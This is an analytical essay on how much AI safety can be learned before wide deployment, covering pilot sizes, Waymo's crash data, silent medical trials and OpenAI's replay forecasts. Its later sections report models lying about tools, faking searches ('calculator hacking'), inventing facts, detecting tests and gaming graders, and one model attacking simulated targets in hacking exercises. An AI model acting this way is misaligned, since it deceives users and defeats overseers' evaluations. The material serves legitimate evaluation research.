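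These models don't describe catastrophic risks well. In all three, damage grows in proportion to use, so a trial with 1% of the population does about 1% of the harm. That is roughly right for bad prescriptions, but not for a system that could help a single user make a biological weapon, where the first 1% of users might do most of the damage. The models also always include a second period in which to use what was learned in the first. If the harm could leave nobody to learn from it, learning through use loses its value, and a regulator would have no reason to accept an expected loss to learn about it. The journal's summary accordingly presents Gans's debate with Acemoglu and Lensman as one about non-existential risks. Acemoglu and Lensman also mention that they assume society is indifferent to risk, and that dropping this assumption could matter a great deal.

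The models also add everyone's gains and losses together. Guerreiro and colleagues say that society can use lump-sum transfers (payments that don't depend on what anyone does) to divide the total however it likes. A test that injures ten patients and later benefits a million people then counts as a success because the million could compensate the ten, though the two-stage policy doesn't require them to. A regulator who relied on that result to justify a pilot would have to find the patients the system had harmed and arrange their compensation separately.

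## How much use it takes to detect rare failures

The model by Guerreiro and colleagues depends on how many users a trial must include before it is certain to reveal a harm, and nobody has measured that number. For failures that occur more or less at random, such as a missed drug interaction, elementary statistics provides much of the answer, and small trials are likely to miss the rare ones.

### The rule of three

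Suppose that a system fails in a fraction p of cases and that each case is independent of the others. The chance of getting through n cases without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate would make a long clean run very unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against high rates. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would have given the clean run less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that survives is the one for which:

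(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

If the AI made no dangerous decisions in the first 250 cases of Utah's prescription pilot, its true rate of dangerous decisions could still be as high as 1.2%, or one in 83. If a chatbot completed 100,000 conversations without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would fail in 3,000 of them.

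The same formula gives the chance that a trial of a given size will contain at least one failure.

| True failure rate | 250 cases | 1,250 cases | 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 71% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 12% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.25% | 1.2% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.025% | 0.12% | 10% |

For rare failures, halving the size of a trial roughly halves its chance of catching one. Gans assumes this, and under that assumption small pilots have little point. For a failure that affects one case in 100, the first few hundred cases provide nearly all the chance of detecting it. Guerreiro and colleagues assume something closer to this. The two models may describe different failures.

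Real trials detect rare failures less well than the table suggests, because somebody has to recognize each failure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) assumed that an auditor would reliably spot a new type of misbehavior only after it had appeared ten times. So with about 700,000 of a model's responses to real users, they could rule out only new types that occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 responses. The rule of three would have given a bound nearly seven times lower.

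The cases also have to be alike to be counted together. Utah's list has nine classes of drugs, so 250 patients spread evenly would be about 28 per class. If a fault affects only one class, 28 cases without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 10% in that class.

### Driving to prove a point

Kalra relied on this kind of arithmetic in warning Congress that nobody could prove driverless cars safe before widespread use. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to answer three questions with 95% confidence. Their benchmarks for human drivers were the 2013 American rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven.

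| What the miles would show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for humans, if the cars have no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What the rate is, to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for humans | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

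The 275 million miles again comes from the rule of three, dividing 3 by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The 8.8 billion is larger because a count's precision improves only with the square root of its size. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years for the shorter distance and 400 years for the longer one.

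If Waymo's eight cars in New York had driven around the clock at that speed without a failure, they would have needed a little over two years to match the human record on injuries and about 157 years on deaths.

The smaller a safety improvement is, the more driving it takes to prove. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles. By their formula, a 10% reduction would take about 51 billion miles, so no developer could show a reduction of that size just by driving the car. This is a problem for the 10% standard in *The Enemy of Good*, which argues for allowing self-driving cars on the road once they are 10% safer than human drivers.

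Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other evidence, such as simulations and tests of particular scenarios, and that even then some uncertainty would remain. They thought pilots might be an essential step before widespread use, with developers, insurers, government and consumers sharing the liability. They also wanted regulations that generate new evidence and change in response to it. Because they had calculated that safety could not be proved in advance, they favored staged release over a ban or unrestricted release.

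### Waymo's 271 million miles

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, almost always with someone ready to take over. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the crash reductions it publishes.

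| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | About 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |

The gap between three crashes and 58 is far too large to be luck. If the human benchmark is right, the true reduction in serious crashes is probably between 85% and 99%, even allowing for chance in so small a count. This supports the claim well that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than the average human driver on these streets.

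Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistical comparison of deaths, and it does not report them separately. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271 million miles. By the rule of three, a record of no deaths over that distance would barely show that the cars were no worse than human drivers. A single death would raise the distance needed to show this to about 435 million miles. Waymo's count of three serious crashes includes any fatal ones, so the published total is consistent with anything from no fatal crashes to roughly the national average.

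The national rate is also a poor benchmark. Waymo advises against using it because crash rates vary widely by place, and the rate counts vehicles in crashes rather than people killed. It is still reasonable to expect that cars with 95% fewer serious crashes also kill fewer people, but this is an inference from serious crashes to fatal ones, and the data on deaths don't yet confirm it.

Results for a single city are even more limited. Waymo's cars had no serious crashes over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. Waymo (2026) presented this as a clear illustration of its safety, but cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of the same result. By June the expected number had risen to about 1.9 and Waymo's cars still had no serious crashes, but by the rule of three their true rate could be about 1.6 times the human one. The evidence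 on less severe crashes is much better, with statistically significant reductions of 94% in airbag crashes and 86% in injury crashes by the end of March. A city can therefore learn a good deal about ordinary crashes from a few million miles of local driving, but it has to rely on data from other cities to learn about the worst ones.

### Whose miles, and which software

The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too little on freeways to include them, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Quartz, summarizing reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*, adds that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads. The record therefore gives little evidence of how safely they would drive on rural roads or in snow.

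Waymo also runs the analysis itself, and critics, including Schwartz in New York, have called for more independent studies. But its findings are more credible because it must report its crashes to the federal road safety agency, it publishes the data for others to check, and its methods have passed peer review. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan, said in a comment that Waymo published that the consistency across cities supports the company's conclusions.

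The benchmark matters too. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in an area, including drunk and distracted ones. That is the right comparison for predicting what happens if robotaxis replace today's traffic, but a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. On the other hand, Waymo doesn't correct for serious human crashes that are never reported to the police, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

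More basically, the software keeps changing. The 271 million miles combine every version Waymo has used without a driver, and the company acknowledges that analyzing each version separately would weaken the statistics. Waymo now drives a little over 4 million miles a week, so a version that lasted one month would cover about 17 million miles. Human drivers would have around 65 injury crashes over that distance, enough for a fair comparison, but fewer than four serious ones. If the new version had no serious crashes, its true rate could still be about 80% of the human rate.

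Each fix may make the car safer, but it also makes the miles already driven weaker evidence about the car now on the road. A developer that never changed the car would eventually know its failure rate very precisely, but would leave most of what it learned unused. To deal with this, Waymo reviews each new release separately before it goes out, which means relying on evidence other than crash counts.

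### Estimating failures before they happen

People who want to learn before wide release can object that developers don't have to wait for deaths, because many severe failures have milder, more frequent versions. Waymo's cars, for example, repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. This usually hurts nobody, so it doesn't appear in crash statistics, but a developer can count such incidents as warnings long before a child is hit.

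Engineers can estimate harm from near misses by multiplying how often they happen by the chance that one causes harm. A modest amount of use is enough to measure how often they happen. For self-driving cars, engineers usually estimate the chance of harm from experience with human drivers, but software may not fail the way people do. Most near misses might end harmlessly if a car brakes faster than any human, but more of them might end in death if it fails to recognize a child at all.

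Simulation can help with the second number. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had been involved in around Chandler, Arizona, and ran its software through them. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations provide useful evidence about fatal crashes without causing any deaths, but they cover only crashes that human drivers have had, and the software might cause others that no human driver would.

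A researcher can put the same question to a language model thousands of times, which isn't possible with a situation on a street. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to forecast failures that had not appeared in testing. Asking once shows only whether the model gave a harmful answer that time, but asking many times may show that a question it seems to refuse gets a harmful answer once in every 10,000 tries. They call this fraction the question's elicitation probability, and it works as a measure of how close the model came to failing.

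Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, found that the highest elicitation probabilities (the chances that a question produces the failure) rise in a regular way as the number of questions grows. Let Q(n) be the probability reached or exceeded by only 1 in n questions. Each time n grows tenfold, −ln Q(n) tends to shrink by the same factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Q is 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest question in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest in 1,000, so that −ln Q has shrunk by a third. If that continues, Q will be about 0.2% for the riskiest question in 10,000 and nearly 2% for the riskiest in 100,000. The method fits a line to the ten riskiest questions in the test and extends it.

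The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly measuring how likely the model was to produce one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across a wider set of tests, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it falsely reassures developers. When the researchers counted harmful instructions in any wording, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest request would elicit such instructions on more than half of its tries.

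A factor of ten is a wide margin, but even a rough warning of a failure that nobody has seen is valuable. A harder problem is that the method assumes the test questions resemble the ones people will ask after release. People trying to misuse a model will change their questions as they go, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the questions differ. They suggest drawing the test questions from past usage or a small beta test. Extrapolation can therefore help developers learn much more from a little deployment, but it doesn't remove the need for some. Their tests also extrapolated no further than a thousandfold.

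Later work shows that the risk of a harmful answer depends heavily on the exact question. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five fairly small models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when asked each one once, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. For one question, a harmless-looking rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the same model from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

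Angell and colleagues found a way to estimate rare failure rates without asking each question 10,000 times. They altered each model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that misbehaves often. They then sampled answers from the unsafe version and gave each harmful answer a weight, equal to how likely the original model was to produce it divided by how likely the unsafe version was. Harmless answers counted as zero, and the average across all answers estimates the original's failure rate. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires an automated judge that can recognize the harm and access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers often lack. They tried it only on single questions, not on long conversations.

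Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied much rarer events, with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Their method breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely steps and multiplies their probabilities, so that nine steps of 1 in 10 make 1 in a billion. They used tiny models, and the event was just the choice of a particular word or word fragment, so this is far from forecasting a disaster. But they found errors in existing methods that would matter there too. Some methods search for an input that triggers the event and, if they find none, give a probability of zero. Others tend to overestimate. When missing a danger does much more harm than a false alarm, a method that overestimates can be the better choice.

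Developers are not yet close to replacing large-scale use with estimates like these. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays past conversations through a new model, and puts its limit at behaviors that occur about once in 200,000 messages. OpenAI still relies on targeted tests for rarer and more severe failures.

### How large a pilot should be

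A few hundred cases are enough to find common faults and roughly measure how often they occur. Utah's doctors questioned about one in eleven of the renewals the AI recommended, and 250 recommendations would be enough to estimate a rate like that to within about four percentage points. A law like Illinois's, which doesn't allow even a small trial with real clients, prevents this kind of learning. A rule that allows a pilot but no wider service still permits most of it, but rules out nearly everything people could learn from use about failures rarer than one in several thousand, unless use continues elsewhere.

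The rule of three can also help a regulator decide how fast to expand a service. After n cases without a failure, the next m cases should produce at most about 3m/n failures on average. If Utah's first phase of 250 patients had no serious failures, the next phase of 1,000 risks up to 12. If all 1,250 cases were clean and the state then opened the service to 100,000 people, it would risk up to 240. Most of the danger in Utah's plan lies in that last step, which has no upper limit on patients. If each new stage were instead four times as large as all the earlier ones combined, each would risk up to 12 failures, as long as the earlier stages had none. Three more stages would bring the total past 100,000 patients.

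This arithmetic doesn't apply when someone is trying to make a system fail. A determined attacker may need only an afternoon to find a fault that ordinary users would trigger once in ten million conversations, and can then repeat it at will. A long record without failures among well-behaved users is therefore almost no evidence that a system can withstand attack. Detecting these failures depends less on how many people use a system than on who they are and what they are trying to do.

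## What a system reveals when it runs without acting

A pilot large enough to catch a rare failure also exposes many people to that risk. Shadow mode avoids this by running the system without anyone acting on its answers. A hospital could run a model on 100,000 patients this way without its mistakes affecting any of them. Hospitals, Waymo and OpenAI have each tried a way to run a system without letting its mistakes take effect, and each method misses something different.

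### A silent trial from start to finish

In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) list "silent evaluation" and "shadow trial" as other names for the silent trial. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe one they ran at a children's hospital in Toronto.

Their model was for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine doesn't drain properly. Many cases clear up by themselves, but some need surgery. Finding out which can take years of repeated ultrasounds, and sometimes a catheter and a radioactive tracer. The model looks at an ultrasound and estimates the chance that the child will need an operation. The team tested it in four steps:

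1. They trained the model on stored ultrasounds and tested it on a fifth of them that they had set aside. The full set held 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients.
2. From August to December 2020, clinicians treated new patients as usual. Separate researchers ran the model on each visit's ultrasound and hid its predictions from the clinicians.
3. The researchers later compared the predictions with the clinicians' decisions to operate.
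4. They looked for the causes of the errors, corrected them, and ran a second silent trial on new patients.

The team's main measure was the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a kidney that needs surgery than to one that doesn't. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on the stored scans but 0.50 in the silent trial, where it flagged all 523 kidneys as needing surgery, including 387 that didn't.

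The team had three possible explanations: the new patients were younger, the balance between left and right kidneys had shifted, and the images looked different. Giving the model each child's age and which kidney the image showed raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, because the model was trained on JPEG images and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the score to 0.85. After the team retrained the model on both sets of scans, it scored 0.91 in the second silent trial.

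More testing on the stored scans would not have exposed this fault, because those scans were all in the old format. The team needed live data to find it, but they didn't need to change any child's care. This is one of the best examples for people who want developers to learn before deployment.

The fault was also easy to notice, because a surgeon would soon have seen that the model was recommending surgery for every baby. The second trial was much too small to rule out subtler faults. For instance, the model identified every obstructed kidney in girls, but there were only six such scans, so at 95% confidence it could still miss up to 39% of them.

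### What the published trials measured

Published silent trials are still fairly rare. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, 2026) found 891 articles from 2015 to 2025, of which 75 met its criteria. Those 75 varied widely in what they called a silent trial, why the trial was run and what they reported. Nearly all gave technical scores such as the AUROC. Far fewer reported checking the system's outputs against the clinical facts on site, and some checks were much more thorough than others. The articles also included relatively little about how staff would use the system.

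Because the methods vary so much, nobody can say how often a silent trial catches a dangerous fault. Teams whose models failed may also have been less willing to publish. There are no formal guidelines yet, though Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* describes a project to write some.

Individual trials suggest that tests on stored data make systems look better than they are. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a system that reads clinical notes for signs of harmful immune reactions, such as inflammation of the heart or lungs. In a three-month silent run in 2025, the system processed 884 notes. Its overall F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.76, lower than on old records. The researchers had expected a drop because the mix of patients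 and the way doctors write notes change over time. The system's severity ratings matched those of human reviewers in only 62% of notes.

Keeping the predictions hidden also prevents them from changing the outcomes used to check them. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports predictions of how long children with heart conditions would stay in hospital, for 1,052 admissions over six months of 2024. If staff had seen a prediction of five days, they might have planned to send the child home on the fifth day, and so helped make the prediction come true.

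### Advice that somebody reads

Hiding the predictions also means nobody learns what clinicians would do with them. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, an article on AI in women's reproductive health, recommends a silent phase to check whether data arrive on time, whether the predicted probabilities are accurate, and how many alerts the system would send. A pilot would then examine whether clinicians understand the alerts, why they override them, and whether the system changes their decisions as intended.

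A study in Kenya shows how much can depend on observing a system in real use. In 2024, clinicians at 16 primary care clinics received advice from a language model built into their record system. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 of the records and found actively harmful advice in 115 of them, or 7.8%, a rate that a silent trial could also have measured.

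A silent trial could not have shown that 67 of the harmful recommendations ended up in the clinicians' final notes, that in 118 cases a risk in the clinician's first notes was gone from the final version, or that clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of cases. Someone who knew only about the 7.8% might have rejected the tool. When the other findings are included, the tool may have removed more risks than it added, although the panel reviewed records and not patients' outcomes. *AI as an intervention* argues that an evaluation should ultimately measure those outcomes. A silent trial can at most measure something that tends to correlate with them.

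### Crashes that a human prevented

In supervised testing of driverless cars, the software does act, but a human prevents many of the crashes that would have shown how safe it is by itself.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) estimates how many collisions human operators prevented during 6.1 million miles of testing around Phoenix. When an operator had taken over, Waymo's researchers simulated what the car would have done otherwise and how other road users would probably have reacted. The cars had 18 real collisions or minor contacts. In the simulations, another 29 would have happened if the operators had not stepped in, so the operators prevented 62% of the total of 47.

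Counting only the real crashes would therefore have made the software look about 2.6 times as safe as it was. The figures describe software from around 2019 and are weak evidence about Waymo's current cars, but any supervised test has the same problem. Waymo's eight cars in New York had no collisions while specialists were at the wheel. Without the company's simulations, outsiders can't tell how many collisions there would have been with nobody at the wheel.

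Simulation could also recover some of what the Minneapolis ordinance would have hidden by keeping a monitor in every car. But researchers have to guess what other people would have done. A driver who sees a robotaxi drifting toward them might brake, or might swerve into a cyclist, and the number of simulated crashes depends on which the researchers assume. Waymo can now check such assumptions against its driverless record, which a company allowed to test only with a human on board doesn't have.

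### Replaying old conversations

A chatbot usually has no human doing the same job beside it. OpenAI's deployment simulation gets around this by using an older model's conversations. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Pick messages at random from users' recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new, unreleased model write the next reply.
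3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix a method of grading each, and count how often each occurs. Those rates are the forecast.
5. If the company releases the model, grade its real conversations in the same way and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026, and made forecasts for the last three. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Some were banned content, such as hate or help with violence, and others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. They excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data.

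The researchers compared the method with OpenAI's older tests, which use conversations that had already drawn misbehavior from earlier models. These tests cover only nine categories, all banned content. Across the three releases, the real rate in one of these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the older tests in seven. In three of the older tests' six misses, neither model had produced any extremist content in those tests, so they could not predict a direction. When the researchers included smaller changes, the gap narrowed, with the simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and the older tests in 16.

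The forecast rates were often close too. According to OpenAI, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast might have been 15 or about 7. But some errors were much larger, as these results for GPT-5.4 show.

| Misbehavior, per 100,000 replies | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
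| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Inventing facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools before the researchers had seen it in the real data. For the bottom three rows, it predicted a fall, but the rate rose. The wrong forecast for emotional reliance is worrying for anyone who wants to use this method on a therapy chatbot.

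### Where the forecasts failed

The simplest forecast is that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was no more accurate than this forecast on average. It was closer in 11 of them, but its errors in the others were large enough to cancel out the gain.

The method did better where behavior changed a lot. It beat the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates shifted by at least 1.5 times, but in only three of the other nine. The result of 12 out of 13 is therefore less useful than it sounds, because a developer finds out which rates have shifted a lot only after release. But a forecast of no change can never provide a warning, so a developer deciding whether to release a model could reasonably prefer a method that sometimes gives a false alarm.

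The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulated rate was 1.7 per 100,000, a twentieth of the real rate. To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The rates still didn't match real use, so most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product, not from changes in what people were asking. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers say they have since fixed the difference they suspect was the main cause.

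As with the kidney scans, a technical detail of the setup had a large effect on the results. The Toronto team discovered its problem in a silent trial, but OpenAI's was discovered only once people were using the model.

The forecasts in the table above were also registered after GPT-5.4's release, though before anyone on the team had looked at the real results. OpenAI had registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered the new forecasts on April 20. The first set beat the older tests' estimates in seven of nine categories, but with so few categories this could have been chance. The researchers later corrected two errors in the comparison data, and both corrections made their own method look worse. They deserve credit for publishing all of this, but the method still needs a test in which the forecasts are final before release.

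The automatic search has found one previously unknown fault, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The search would have found it before that release if OpenAI had been using the method then. But calculator hacking was fairly common, so this one success is weak evidence of how many rarer faults the search would miss.

### Whether the model knows it is being tested

A test is less informative if the system can detect it, because the system might behave well only when it detects one. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Replaying real conversations should help, since they don't look like tests.

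Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it thought someone was testing its behavior. They also searched for metagaming, their term for reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the answer.

| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Older tests of misbehavior |
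|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | About 100% |
| Reasoning mentions being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62–76% |

By these measures, replay was almost the same as real use. (Many of the real conversations that the copy mistook for tests came from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.) But this was an easy case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. A new model has to continue a different model's conversations, and it might notice that the earlier replies aren't its own.

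Replay is harder when a model can act, for example by editing files or running commands. Letting an unreleased model do this on real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the result of each action, using the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past results, and read-only access to outside services. In a test with GPT-5.5, a judge saw a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. The judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

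The newest results are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from a mixture of models, so that comparison isn't exact. The judge mistook Astra's simulated sessions for real ones 42.6% of the time, so they were somewhat easier to recognize as simulations than GPT-5.5's.

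In the same simulation, Astra took 34 actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 for Sol. The reduction was just as large when OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested. That is decent evidence that Astra really behaves better, but OpenAI could exclude only the awareness that a model writes down. Apollo Research, a safety lab that tested Astra separately, found evaluation awareness in up to half of its samples and concluded that a low rate of misbehavior in those tests was not substantial evidence about the model either way.

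Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs where the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits. It often considered that the setting might be fake, and sometimes spotted real flaws in it. The institute could not yet tell whether Astra would have attacked targets it believed were real.

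### Situations a system creates for itself

A system that runs without acting, even on a perfect recording of someone else's work, never encounters the situations its own actions would create.

Suppose a human drives while the software records what it would have done. The human brakes for a junction, and the software would have braked a second later. The recording shows a small disagreement. By then, the software is receiving images from a car that the human has already slowed down, so it never has to handle approaching the junction too fast. The human's driving keeps preventing the software's mistakes from having consequences.

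Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much difference this can make. They considered a system that learns to copy an expert over a task of T steps. Let ε be its average error rate per step in the situations that the expert gets into, and let each bad step cost at most 1. If a mistake has no effect on what comes later, the expected cost of the system's mistakes is:

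T × ε

If a mistake can put the system somewhere it has never learned to handle, it may go on making mistakes until the task ends. In that case Ross and Bagnell could guarantee only that the extra cost is no more than:

T² × ε

For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the first formula gives 0.1 mistakes and the second gives 10. So a system that made one mistake per thousand steps while shadowing a human might make one mistake in every ten tasks once it acts on its own, or it might make ten in every task.

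The worst case is when all the mistakes fall on the first step. An average of 0.001 over 100 steps then means a 10% chance of a mistake on that step, and a system that never recovers gets all 100 steps wrong after making it. That averages 10 bad steps per task. If the chance of a mistake is instead the same at every step, but the system still never recovers, the average is about 5. Most real systems recover from many of their mistakes and average far fewer bad steps than in either case. The shadow recording has one disagreement per thousand steps in all these cases, so it can't show how well the system recovers.

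Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy in which the system acts some of the time and an expert says what it should have done in the situations it reaches. Training on those corrections can keep the total error growing roughly in proportion to T instead of T². Supervised driving is similar, because the car's own actions affect which situations it reaches and a human is there to correct it. It therefore provides information that shadow mode cannot, even though the human's interventions conceal how the worst episodes would have ended.

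How much a silent trial misses depends on the system's job. The kidney model gives one answer per scan, and a mistake doesn't change the next scan, so a silent trial misses very little. It would miss more with a system that adjusted a patient's drugs every day, because each dose affects the patient's condition the next day. Researchers can look for past patients whose doctors made the same choices the AI would have made, but the number of matches falls quickly as the decisions add up. If the doctors agree with the AI on 90% of decisions, only about 12% of patients will match over 20 decisions in a row.

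Chatbots seem to be somewhere in between. OpenAI's simulation generates only one new reply per conversation, and early experiments with several replies didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. This suggests that compounding errors are a small problem in ordinary chats, where a user can object to a bad answer. It is much weaker evidence about people who confide in a chatbot for months, because one reply from a new model can't show how the relationship would have developed. That limitation could explain the poor forecast for emotional reliance, but so could faults in the simulation.

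Coding agents can take hundreds of actions for a single request, and errors have the most room to build up in these long sessions. The model that simulates the results of those actions lets an agent face the consequences of its own choices, which ordinary shadow mode doesn't allow. But the original session, one of the simulation's best sources of realism, becomes a poor guide once the new agent does something its predecessor didn't.

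### Who supplied the conversations

Replay lets a developer learn a good deal about a new model before anyone relies on it. If OpenAI had seen the threefold rise in lying about tools early enough, it could have tried to fix it before any user encountered it. This supports the view that developers can do much of their safety learning before release.

But every replayed conversation comes from a person who used an earlier model and ran whatever risks it posed. The method can't help with the first system deployed in a role, because there are no earlier conversations to replay. It also needs recent conversations. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehavior often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, and they suspect the most recent conversations give the best forecasts.

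An experiment with public data gives a rough idea of how quickly old conversations become less useful. WildChat is a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. When OpenAI's researchers replayed 100,000 of these through its newer models, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The forecasts also correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is surprisingly good for data two or three years old from people who may not have been typical users.

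Predictions from old public chats were much worse for newer kinds of use. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) singled out six categories of fault closest to work done by agents, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background. Prediction errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the others. Few people in 2023 asked chatbots to carry out long tasks with tools, so the old conversations contain little that would bring out these faults.

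Outsiders can also use public data to check a company's claims. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat messages through 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model look for misbehavior. A testing tool built by Anthropic also covered 11 of those models and ranked them in almost the same order. But outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, and without it the forecasts for concealed uncertainty were about three times less accurate. Even OpenAI's graders depend on that reasoning to catch some kinds of dishonesty, so a model that wrote down less of it could appear to have improved when it hadn't.

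Requiring developers to replay recent conversations through each new chatbot before releasing it would therefore slow learning only slightly, as long as people could keep using the previous model. But barring AI from a whole role would cut off new conversations. Developers could still replay old ones, but the WildChat results suggest that these would be least useful for learning about whatever people had started doing since.

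Silent trials don't have this problem, because they need a human doing the job rather than an earlier AI. A ban that allowed them would let a hospital keep testing new models on live scans indefinitely. Silent trials would be less useful for therapy. Experts could judge the advice a silent system would have given a client, but the client would be responding to the human therapist, so developers would learn very little about how a whole course of the system's therapy would affect the client.

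## Whether failures seen in use are repaired

Silent trials and replayed conversations let developers find some faults before anyone relies on a system. The argument for deployment is about the remaining faults, which appear only when a passenger, a patient or a passer-by encounters them. Those encounters make AI safer only if somebody notices the fault, a report reaches people who can act on it, they work out the cause, and their repair lasts. Waymo, Cruise and OpenAI have all dealt with such faults in public, with very different results.

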